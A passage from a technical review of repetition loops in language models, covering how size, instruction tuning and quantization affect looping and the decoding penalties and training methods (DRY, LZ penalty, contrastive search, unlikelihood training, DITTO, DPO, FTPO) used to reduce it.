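| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
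| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52% | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44% | 28% |

This supports Pipis and colleagues with a different definition of a loop, but for a model family that they had already tested. *LoopGuard* reports that smaller models also start looping earlier and more often on prompts with long inputs, such as extracting data from news articles. (Its test is also called LoopBench but is unrelated to the one by Duan and colleagues.)

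Training can affect looping more than model size does. At a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15 percent of LoopBench problems, while Qwen3-8B, which has the same number of parameters, looped on 29 percent. The DeepSeek model also looped less than every 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the study.

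## The effects of model size, instruction tuning and quantization

Finished models differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows why one loops more than another. Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data gives clearer evidence of the effect of size. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) did this with the Pythia family, whose eight sizes run from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The paper also tested OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and instruction-tuned versions from each family (Pythia's are called Dolly).

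### From repeating to inventing

Their main test uses 95 prompts for lists that are longer than the number of correct answers, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". Each prompt has at most 15 correct answers, and the model continues the list with greedy decoding. The researchers counted an answer as correct or invented the first time it appeared, and as a repeat after that.

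In one example, a model had to list 25 planets of the solar system. It named the eight real ones, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and filled the last 12 places by repeating four of those five names. Then it kept repeating the whole list.

The smaller Pythia models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. The pattern was the same when the prompt did not ask for a particular number of answers, with repeats falling from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and invented answers rising from 2.9 to 6.2 as model size increased.

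Better knowledge cannot fully explain the pattern, because the pattern also appeared when prompts asked for works by people who do not exist, such as the made-up manga artist Haru Tanemura. Models with fewer than a billion parameters invented about 15 percent of their answers to these prompts, while larger models invented more than 30 percent and repeated themselves less.

Longer training had a similar effect. After only 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated facts, and later versions repeated less and invented more. Instruction tuning also generally shifted models from repetition towards invention, more strongly in OLMo and Llama than in Dolly, which was tuned less.

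Ivgi and colleagues conclude that models under uncertainty fall back on one of three behaviors. The weakest models repeat, stronger ones produce "degenerate text", and the strongest invent facts. They use "degenerate text" more narrowly than usual, to mean near-copies and rephrasings. The evidence for this middle behavior is thinner, because they did not count it in the lists, and their measure for biographies, the share of distinct tokens, does not distinguish rephrasing from exact copying. That share fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens for the weaker models, compared with a typical 0.7 to 0.8 in Wikipedia articles.

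Within a single output, the order is reversed, with correct answers usually coming first, then invented ones, then repeats. This held for every combination of model and dataset in the statistical test. The labels partly determine this order, because an answer can count as a repeat only after it has appeared once.

The researchers created uncertainty through their choice of questions and did not measure it inside the models. The repetition may also have a more mechanical explanation. When a list needs another item and no new name is probable, copying can make an earlier name the most likely choice. A larger model may have more plausible names to produce before that happens.

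Sampling involved the same trade-off as model size. With a higher temperature or a larger $p$ in top-p sampling, the models repeated themselves less but invented more facts, and a higher temperature also reduced the number of correct answers. This can be worse for readers, because invented facts are harder to notice than repeated lines.

Later work only partly confirms the effect of size. In tests by Mahaut and Franzon, the smallest Pythia model looped most, but the two larger ones hardly differed from each other. The smallest model's cycles also tended to be very short, compared with about 25 tokens in the larger ones. Researchers still disagree about the effect of size in reasoning models.

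### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning can reduce loops by training a model on less repetitive data, as the Alpaca experiment with Llama 2 suggested. It also teaches the model to stop. Developers often train base models on sequences of fixed length, so these models rarely produce an end token and keep writing until they reach the output limit. Ivgi and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were more likely to end a list early. The tuned Llama 3 70B gave fewer answers of every kind, including correct ones, because it often stopped or changed the subject.

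A model that stops early has less chance to start a loop. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of starting one in each stretch of 100 tokens. A 200-token answer then has a 4 percent chance of containing a loop, and a 2,000-token answer has a 33 percent chance. A tuned model that writes shorter answers would therefore loop less often even if its tendency to loop had not changed. To measure that tendency, researchers would have to compare base and tuned models on outputs of equal length.

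Counting can also hide loops if the count stops before the repetition begins. When Ivgi and colleagues showed base models examples of short lists followed by a new topic, Pythia-410M seemed to learn to move on, but inspection showed that it nearly always wrote a list of about five facts and then repeated that list indefinitely.

Tuned models may also repeat themselves in ways that loop detectors do not check for. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions and found that every tuned version reused recent sentence structures more often. The rate rose from 16.3 to 25.7 percent for Llama-3.2-1B and from 14.4 to 22.6 percent for Gemma-3-27B. These are raw rates, so they include structures that recur only because they are common.

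An assistant can still loop like a base model when it is made to keep writing, as with a request for a list longer than it can fill or a long chain of thought. Greedy decoding adds to the risk. Asking the model to stop is not a reliable fix. When Ivgi and colleagues told tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all the models made up even more facts.

### Storing a model in fewer bits

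Quantization means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, which saves memory and usually speeds up generation. Developers typically release weights (the parameters) with 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

The simplest method rounds each weight to one of $2^b$ evenly spaced values, where $b$ is the number of bits. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the distance between neighboring values as

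$$s = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{2^b - 1},$$

where $X$ is the set of weights that share a scale, often a group of 128. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.42 in a group that ranges from −0.75 to 0.75.

| Bits | Available values | Step size | 0.42 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.006 | 0.421 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.214 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Better methods choose the scales or adjust the remaining weights so that the errors do less damage. Some also quantize activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) and the KV cache, which stores attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

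### How rounding could start a loop

Rounding errors change the logits slightly, which matters most when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a reasoning model is choosing between "So", which leads to the answer, and "Wait", which leads back to an earlier step. If "So" has a logit 0.1 higher, its probability is 52 percent. An error that moves the gap by 0.3 in favor of "Wait" lowers this to 45 percent, so greedy decoding now picks "Wait". If the logit of "So" is 6 higher, the same error lowers its probability only from 99.8 to 99.7 percent.

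Tiny numerical differences can change which token greedy decoding picks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B, both by itself and batched with other requests in four different ways. In one of the four, the output diverged from the unbatched output at token 58.

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, looked for the effect of near-ties by running a 16-bit model and its 3-bit version on identical text. The two models' probabilities differed most where the 16-bit model was already uncertain (the rank correlation between KL divergence and entropy was 0.92). The differences were among the largest for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest for mathematical symbols. The correlation comes partly from the softmax, because small errors barely change a probability close to 100 percent.

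If a changed choice leads the model back to earlier text, self-reinforcement could turn that return into a loop. This last step is plausible, but Lotfi and colleagues did not test it because they measured hesitation and length rather than verbatim loops.

### Measurements at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu and colleagues found that the best 8-bit methods reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and that 4-bit weights reduced it only slightly more. Output length stayed about the same with 8-bit quantization and with 4-bit weights, but it increased with 3-bit weights and when weights, activations and cache all had 4 bits, especially in the smallest model. In their abstract, however, they state that quantized models do not write longer outputs.

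Lotfi and colleagues give figures for that model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 500 competition mathematics problems. GPTQ and AWQ are two methods of quantizing weights.

| Version | Accuracy | Average chain of thought (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 |

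The two 3-bit versions show that the quantization method can matter as much as the number of bits. In the AWQ version, 139 of 265 wrong answers came from chains of thought that had reached the correct solution and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 in the 16-bit model. Such a model may repeatedly return to earlier reasoning without copying a sentence exactly. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that quantized models with 4 to 30 billion parameters often keep their accuracy but revisit earlier reasoning more.

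### Loops below 3 bits

Verbatim loops are easier to find in models quantized below 3 bits. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B at an average of 2.79 bits, after further training to recover lost accuracy. With greedy decoding on 200 competition problems, 70 percent of its outputs ended in repeated eight-token runs, compared with 12 percent for the 16-bit model. The two versions stopped at similar rates over the first few dozen tokens and diverged only later, so a test with short answers could miss the problem.

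*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) compared two larger Qwen3 models at 16 and 2 bits, with a sampling temperature of 0.6. The last column gives the share of 2-bit chains of thought that the model finished.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 2-bit | Ended, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | School mathematics | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
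| Qwen3-32B | Competition mathematics | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | School mathematics | 96.1% | 52.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The larger model looped mainly on hard tasks, while the smaller one looped on nearly all tasks. Across models and tests, accuracy fell more where looping increased more (a correlation of −0.85). Some loops began before the model had found an answer, and others began after it had written one.

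The extra length can cancel the benefit of quantization. In eight model-test pairs with unstable reasoning, the average chain of thought grew from 1,792 to 12,222 tokens, and the 2-bit models took about four times as long to finish as the 16-bit ones. Alimaskina and colleagues warn that a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens hides much of this increase because it cuts loops off early.

Two-bit weights do not always cause loops, however. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) tested a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 120 programming problems. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

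| Version | Problems solved | Reached the token limit | Reached it in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, all experts | 110 | 8 | 0 |
| 2-bit, all experts | 107 | 11 | 0 |
| 2-bit, a quarter of the experts | 71 | 44 | 44 |

The remaining experts in the last version were identical to those in the 2-bit version above it, so removing the others caused the loops. The contrast with Qwen3-8B could be due to size, the quantization method or the task. Jha did not test a 16-bit version, but there were no loops at 2 or 4 bits, so quantization had not increased looping.

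Precision also matters outside the weights. Some recent models replace part of their attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that they update at every token, so rounding errors can build up. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) stored this state in Qwen3.5-9B with 16 bits instead of 32. The number of runs that reached a 32,000-token limit in exact loops rose from 72 to 113. Of 150 problems that reached the limit only with the 16-bit state, 108 finished with a limit of 128,000 tokens, and 40 of the other 42 ended in exact loops. Another model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, also wrote more with the 16-bit state but almost never looped, so longer reasoning and looping are separate effects.

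*STEPQuant* (2026) found that a Kimi model with a 4-bit state averaged 63,400 tokens on AIME problems, close to the limit of 65,536, and gave almost no correct answers. Those figures do not show how many of the outputs were loops.

### Official advice and user reports

Model cards, the documentation that accompanies a model, treat repetition as a known risk of quantized versions. Qwen's card for a compressed Qwen3-8B recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 for quantized models. This penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared. The card also warns against greedy decoding in reasoning mode. The card for the 8-bit Qwen3-1.7B recommends the same penalty if "significant endless repetitions" occur.

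Users report similar problems, but usually without a comparison that would identify the cause. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports endless repetition in nearly every quantized version they tried, both 8-bit and 4-bit. Sometimes the model called the same tool with the same settings dozens of times. The user did not report testing the 16-bit model, so the cause could be the model or the software running it rather than quantization. In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user's 4-bit Gemma 4 12B kept looping in its chain of thought after they lowered the temperature to 0.85.

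### Separating size, tuning and precision

The effects of model size and precision on looping depend on each other. Liu and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ lowered average accuracy by 16.6 percentage points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 6.8 in the 7-billion one, 5.3 in the 14-billion one and 3.2 in the 32-billion one. A large model can therefore be the better choice even when it has to be compressed. Two 3-bit, 32-billion-parameter models each used about as much memory as a 16-bit, 7-billion-parameter model and scored about 17 points higher on programming problems.

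The best-supported effect of size is that, among base models trained on the same data, larger models repeat less and invent more. Ivgi and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter Llama models at 8 bits and the others at 16, so their comparison mixes size with precision, though 8-bit quantization usually changes little. Instruction tuning changes both what a model writes and when it stops, and Ivgi and colleagues' experiments do not separate the two effects. The evidence that quantization increases looping is strongest below 3 bits and in small models, but most studies at 3 bits and above measured length or accuracy and did not count loops.

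A full test would run base and instruction-tuned models of several sizes, each at several precisions, and count loops by the same rule in outputs of equal length.

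## Repetition penalties and training against repetition

The presence penalty that Qwen recommends for its compressed models is one of several rules that lower the scores of repeated tokens during generation. These rules need no retraining, but most of them do not distinguish loops from necessary repetition. Further training can instead change the model's own probabilities so that loops become rarer even with greedy decoding.

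### Dividing the logits

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rule that software usually calls the repetition penalty. The researchers wanted to keep greedy decoding for questions with one right answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes gives a wrong answer. Greedy decoding gets Canberra right but tends to loop in longer text. Their rule divides the logit of every token that the model has already written by a constant $\theta$:

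$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/(\tau I_i))}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/(\tau I_j))}, \qquad I_i = \begin{cases}\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has already appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They recommend greedy decoding with a $\theta$ of about 1.2, and add that the method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 3, and only the first has appeared before. The odds of sampling the first rather than the second are $e^{4-3}$, or 2.7 to 1. With a repetition penalty of 1.2, the first logit becomes 4/1.2, or 3.33, and the odds fall to 1.4 to 1.

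This result depends on where the logits lie relative to zero. The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all of them changes no probability. Training therefore does not fix their zero point, but it changes the effect of division. In each row below, the repeated token's logit leads by 1, so the original odds are 2.7.

| Original logits | After the penalty | New odds |
|---|---|---|
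| 14 and 13 | 11.67 and 13 | 0.26 |
| 4 and 3 | 3.33 and 3 | 1.4 |
| 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 | 2.7 |
| −1 and −2 | −0.83 and −2 | 3.2 |

In the last row the penalty makes the repeat more likely, because dividing a negative number by 1.2 brings it closer to zero. The usual remedy is to multiply negative logits by $\theta$ instead, which turns −1 into −1.2 and lowers the odds to 2.2. docs.rs' *llm chain llama sys*, which documents llama.cpp functions, lists the CTRL penalty "with negative logit fix". With the fix, the penalty lowers the odds of a repeat as intended, but the size of the effect still depends on the zero point, so a setting of 1.2 can be mild for one model and severe for another.

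*SweCTRL-Mini* (2023) reports that a Swedish model of the same kind produced many short repeated phrases without the penalty. Stronger penalties made text lengths vary more, up to a point, possibly because penalizing periods and common words also changes when the model produces its end token.

### Subtracting from the logits

Presence and frequency penalties avoid the zero-point problem by subtracting. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula

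$$z_j \leftarrow z_j - c_j\,\alpha_{\text{freq}} - \mathbb{1}[c_j > 0]\,\alpha_{\text{pres}},$$

where $c_j$ is the number of times the model has already written token $j$. The presence penalty $\alpha_{\text{pres}}$ applies once, however often the token has appeared, while the frequency penalty $\alpha_{\text{freq}}$ grows with every use. A presence penalty of 0.5 lowers the odds in the example from 2.7 to 1.6 in every row of the table.

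OpenAI suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 for a modest reduction in repetition. Values up to 2 suppress it strongly but can noticeably lower quality.

Even the highest of these values has little effect on an established loop. If a looping token has a probability of 99.9 percent, a presence penalty of 2 lowers it only to about 99.3 percent. A frequency penalty of 0.3 would eventually displace the token, but only after at least 24 uses, or more if its logit keeps rising with each copy.

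The frequency penalty also causes problems in long chains of thought because it isn't adjusted for length. If a common word makes up 4 percent of a 10,000-token text, a penalty of 0.3 lowers its logit by 120, effectively banning it. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) show that QwQ-32B, with a frequency penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, repeated one token on an AIME problem until the penalty grew too large, then switched to another token and repeated that.

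Settings do not always carry over from one program to another. *Fixing frequency penalty*, a correction to text-generation-inference, Hugging Face's software for running models, notes that the earlier code ignored how often a token had appeared. That code also scaled positive and negative logits differently, which OpenAI's formula does not do.

### Damage to names, code and sums

All of these penalties apply to tokens that a text may need to repeat. Raschka warns that strong settings can damage code, quotations, names such as "New York" and structured output with recurring field names. In the earlier example of an array of 256 zeros, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 would lower the zero's logit by 20 after 200 entries, and the separating comma's logit by as much.

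Arithmetic is vulnerable to repetition penalties because there are only ten digits. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90 percent to the correct next digit, 7, and 10 percent to the wrong digit, 8. If 7 has already appeared five times and 8 has not, a frequency penalty of 0.5 subtracts 2.5 from the logit of 7. This raises the probability of the wrong digit to 58 percent.

Some products exempt certain tokens from the repetition penalty. NovelAI's *Repetition Penalty Whitelist* covers all ten digits, punctuation, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "not". The exemption keeps the penalty from interfering with arithmetic, but it also means the penalty does not discourage loops of digits. NovelAI's separate penalty for recurring phrases still applies to the exempt tokens.

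### Penalizing phrases instead of words

N-gram blocking can prevent repeated phrases while still allowing single words to repeat. It sets a token's probability to zero if that token would complete a run of $n$ tokens that already occurs in the text. With $n = 3$, "I love oranges . I love" cannot continue with "oranges".

Blocking prevents all verbatim loops, because every such loop eventually repeats a run of $n$ tokens. But if each word is one token, an article written under three-token blocking could contain "New York City" only once. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, object that blocking also removes repetition that occurs naturally in human text. Blocking suits summaries better, because a short summary rarely needs the same three-word phrase twice. *Learning to Break the Loop* used three-token blocking in its summarization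 tests. Raschka adds that blocking doesn't stop a model from repeating a point in different words.

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", replaces the ban with a penalty that grows as a copy gets longer. Suppose the last $m$ tokens of the text match an earlier passage. The token that came next in that passage would extend the copy, so DRY lowers its logit. Aspose's *DryMultiplier* gives the penalty as

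$$\text{multiplier} \times \text{base}^{\,m - \text{allowed length}}$$

and calls a multiplier of 0.8 the classic strength. text-generation-webui's *DRY*, the code change that added the method to a popular program for running models, sets the base to 1.75 and the allowed length to 2. With these values, the penalty is:

| Matching tokens | Taken off the logit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 |
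| 10 | 70 |

A match of six tokens is therefore enough to stop greedy decoding from choosing a token with a probability of 99.9 percent, so it could not finish a second copy of a ten-token sentence. The penalty does not affect "New York", since a match of one token is below the allowed length, but it does affect a long official name or a standard line of code.

DRY also has a list of sequence breakers, which in text-generation-webui are the line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A match does not continue across a breaker. This keeps DRY from penalizing the recurring labels in lists and scripts, but it probably also keeps it from penalizing some loops. When Gemma 4 gave "Volans" as every constellation after number 47, each new line had a different number and only a few tokens, so no long match could build up.

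### A penalty based on compression

The LZ penalty of Ginart and colleagues borrows from LZ77, the compression method behind gzip. A token that continues an earlier passage costs few bits to compress, while a token that has not appeared recently costs many. The method adds this cost to the logit, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. For a token $v$ and a vocabulary $V$, the cost in bits, up to a constant, is

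$$\Delta(v) = \begin{cases}\log_2 |V| & \text{if } v \text{ is not in the recent text}\\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if } v \text{ occurred at distance } \delta \text{ but continues no match}\\ \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{l\,d}\right) - 1 & \text{if } v \text{ extends a match of length } l \text{ at distance } d.\end{cases}$$

The researchers used a window of 512 tokens and a strength of 0.15. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a new token gains about 2.55. A token from the window gains at most 1.35 if it doesn't extend a match and loses up to 0.15 if it does.

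At this strength, the length of the match can change a logit by no more than 0.15 under the formula Ginart and colleagues give, although they say that the penalty grows quickly with length. The bonus for new tokens therefore matters far more. The largest possible shift between two tokens is 2.7, which changes their odds by a factor of about 15. A token with a probability of 99.9 percent would still be by far the most likely after such a shift. The penalty probably works by steering the text away from repetition before self-reinforcement has made the next copy nearly certain.

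With the LZ penalty, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B produced effectively no loops on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions, even with greedy decoding, and accuracy did not fall. With the best setting of the CTRL penalty, up to about 4 percent of low-temperature outputs still looped. The frequency penalty did much worse. The researchers tried only three strengths of the LZ penalty and found that 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high, so the strength may need retuning for other models. They also expect the penalty to do badly when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times.

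The penalty slowed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 0.55 percent and a 32-billion-parameter one by 0.03 percent. Another advantage is that it treats a word as new if the word last appeared more than 512 tokens ago, whereas the standard penalties keep counting it.

### Comparing hidden states

Contrastive search does not look for repeated tokens at all. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, proposed taking the $k$ most probable candidates and choosing the one that maximizes

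$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v) - \alpha \max_j\, s(h_v, h_j),$$

where $h_v$ is the model's hidden state for candidate $v$, $h_j$ is the hidden state of an earlier token, and $s$ is their cosine similarity. The second term is large if the candidate closely resembles anything already in the text. At $\alpha = 0$ the method is greedy decoding.

Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.6 and a highest similarity of 0.95, while another has 0.2 and 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.6$, their scores are −0.33 and −0.10, so the method picks the less probable candidate. It takes extra computation because the model has to compute a hidden state for every candidate.

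The method fails if all hidden states look alike, since every candidate then gets nearly the same penalty and the most probable one wins. This was the case in the smallest GPT-2, where tokens in the same sentence had similarities above 0.95. Su and colleagues therefore trained the model further with an added loss, a method they call SimCTG. For a text of $n$ tokens, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \max\{0,\; \rho - 1 + s(h_i, h_j)\}.$$

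With a margin $\rho$ of 0.5, for example, it penalizes every pair of tokens whose similarity exceeds 0.5. The table shows the percentage of four-token runs that are repeated in continuations of Wikipedia articles. For human-written text, it is 0.28%.

| Training | Greedy | Top-p (0.95) | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.05 | 0.43 | 32.44 |
| SimCTG | 60.17 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Human raters gave text generated by SimCTG with contrastive search a coherence score of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.92 for text generated by ordinary training with top-p sampling.

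Su and colleagues argued that crowded hidden states are an underlying cause of degeneration. Their table gives little support for this, because greedy decoding looped almost as much after the training had spread the states out.

Later that year, Su reconsidered the premise that crowded hidden states cause repetition. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) measured crowding in 38 models across 16 languages, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 had crowded hidden states. GPT-2 Large did not, yet it still looped under greedy decoding. Crowding therefore cannot be the general cause, and most models do not need SimCTG training.

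The evidence for contrastive search itself is stronger. With GPT-2 Large and no further training, it scored 92.5 out of 100 for diversity, compared with 93.6 for top-p sampling and 5.4 for greedy decoding. Su and Collier also report a large advantage in coherence, but they measure it by the text's average log-probability under another model. Looping text scores even higher on that measure, so this advantage is weak evidence. Their human evaluations are more useful, and in 12 of the 16 languages, raters judged the method's output about as good as human writing.

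### Penalizing repeats in training

Ordinary training only rewards the correct next token. The unlikelihood training of Welleck and colleagues also penalizes wrong ones that would repeat an earlier token. At each position $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid w_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $C_t$ contains every token that has appeared earlier in the text except the correct one. If the model gives one such token a probability of 50 percent, the sum grows by 0.69. At 1 percent, it grows by only 0.01.

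This method still uses only human text. In the sequence-level version, the model instead writes 100-token continuations with greedy decoding, and the loss penalizes every token that belongs to a repeated n-gram. Generating text during training is slow, but 1,500 updates were enough, and only about half of them used the model's own text. The table shows results for a model trained on Wikipedia. Repetition is the percentage of four-token runs that are repeats, which is 0.6% in human text.

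| Training | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2 | 52.3 | 25.64 |
| Token-level | 28.3 | 33.6 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7 | 1.9 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8 | 1.3 | 26.72 |

In one example, the text was about a song with excerpts in several languages. The ordinary model listed a few languages and then repeated "Portuguese" until the end. After both kinds of training, the model finished the list with German and went on to describe the verses.

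When both models used beam search, crowdworkers preferred the fully trained model to the ordinary one in 82 percent of comparisons. They preferred it to top-p sampling in 59 percent and to four-token blocking in 60 percent, but neither preference was statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to these two methods in 83 and 74 percent of comparisons, respectively.

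Welleck and colleagues conclude that the standard training objective is a primary cause of degeneration. As part of their evidence, they report that the model's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62 percent of the time, while the actual next word did so only 49 percent of the time. But a top prediction is usually a common word, so even a perfect model's top predictions would probably repeat recent words more often than the actual text does. Like the success of repetition dropout, the success of the new loss does not establish what starts the loops.

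Token-level unlikelihood training penalizes repeated tokens but exempts the correct next token. *Learning to Break the Loop* is therefore not quite right to object that this training penalizes repeats whether or not the text needs them. The objection fits the sequence-level version better, because the model writes freely and there is no correct token to exempt. The loss then penalizes even a necessary second mention of a long name.

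### Training on artificial loops

DITTO, the method proposed in *Learning to Break the Loop*, targets self-reinforcement directly. The researchers take a sentence from the training data and repeat it until it fills the model's input. They then train the model to make each copy less probable than the one before. For token $l$ of the $n$-th repeat, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{n,l} = -\log\bigl(1 - \lvert p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p_{n-1,l} \rvert\bigr).$$

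The loss is zero when the token's probability is exactly $\lambda$ times its probability in the previous copy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 80 percent in the first copy should have 40 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. Half of the updates use ordinary text so that the model still learns to repeat names and set phrases where they belong.

The table compares the methods on Wikipedia text with greedy decoding. The last two columns give the percentages of repeated four-token runs and repeated sentences.

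| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity | Repeated runs | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 25.68 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 0.57 | 26.98 | 28.3 | 7.4 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 0.48 | 25.95 | 7.6 | 0.05 |
| DITTO | 0.77 | 24.33 | 22.0 | 2.85 |
| Human text | – | – | 1.1 | 0.01 |

Unlikelihood training at both levels removed more repetition than DITTO, but the text it produced often had little to do with the opening. Human judges preferred DITTO in 65 percent of comparisons between the two. DITTO's output still contained 20 times as many repeated runs as human text, which is unsurprising because DITTO trains only against repeated whole sentences.

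The researchers also repeated their self-reinforcement test on the trained models. The probability of a sentence still rose with each copy after unlikelihood training, but fell rapidly after DITTO. However, the test uses the same kind of artificial repetition as DITTO's training, so it shows that the training worked on that kind of repetition, but not how the model would behave in a loop it generated itself.

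DITTO had much less repetition to remove with sampling. Top-k sampling from the ordinary model produced 1.6 percent repeated runs, close to the 1.1 percent in human text, and DITTO reduced this to 1.0 percent.

### Rejecting outputs that loop

Newer methods often use preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs, one better than the other. *DharmaOCR* applies it to models that transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. A loop spoils the page's transcription, and in some of the paper's tests a looping request also nearly doubled the computing time for the whole set of requests.

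The method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For an input $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_\ell$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_\ell \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_\ell \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the model favors the preferred output more than the copy did.

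Four models each transcribed 23,726 pages, and a large language model scored the results alongside a reference transcription. The researchers used these scores to build 49,170 pairs, deliberately keeping looping transcriptions as rejected examples. The table shows the percentage of 496 test pages on which each model looped until it reached the length limit.

| Model | Original | After training on correct examples | After DPO as well |
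|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60 | 3.23 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96 | 16.13 | 4.03 |

DPO reduced looping in all five models, but some of the percentages are based on very few looping pages. In the largest relative reduction, which the paper gives as 87.6 percent, the count fell from eight pages to one. Gemma's drop from 80 pages to 20 is stronger evidence. In the smallest Qwen model, training on correct examples had made looping more common, and DPO did not fully reverse the increase. That model's transcription score also fell from 0.819 to 0.793.

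The pairs also differed in completeness, accuracy and formatting, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rejecting loops.

### Changing one token at a time

DPO on whole outputs lowers the probability of everything in the rejected text, including the part before the loop. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents a more targeted method for a related problem, the stock phrases that recur across a model's separate texts. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appears about 85,500 times as often as in human writing. DRY cannot catch such phrases because it compares a text only with itself.

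Simply banning a word or phrase works badly because software usually has to ban its first token. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning it also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". The Antislop sampler instead waits until the whole phrase has appeared, then goes back to its first token, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1, and samples again. This fully suppressed up to 8,000 phrases without lowering writing quality, but going back so often made generation 69 to 96 percent slower.

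To avoid that cost, Paech and colleagues used the sampler's corrections as training data for a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each example is an unfinished text with one rejected next token $r$, such as "Elara", and a set $C$ of acceptable alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". If $y$ stands for the logits, the main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,m - (y_c - y_r)}\bigr)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}.$$

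It pushes each alternative above the rejected token until it leads by the margin $m$. The weight $w_c$ then drops to zero and the push stops. Two further terms limit the side effects:

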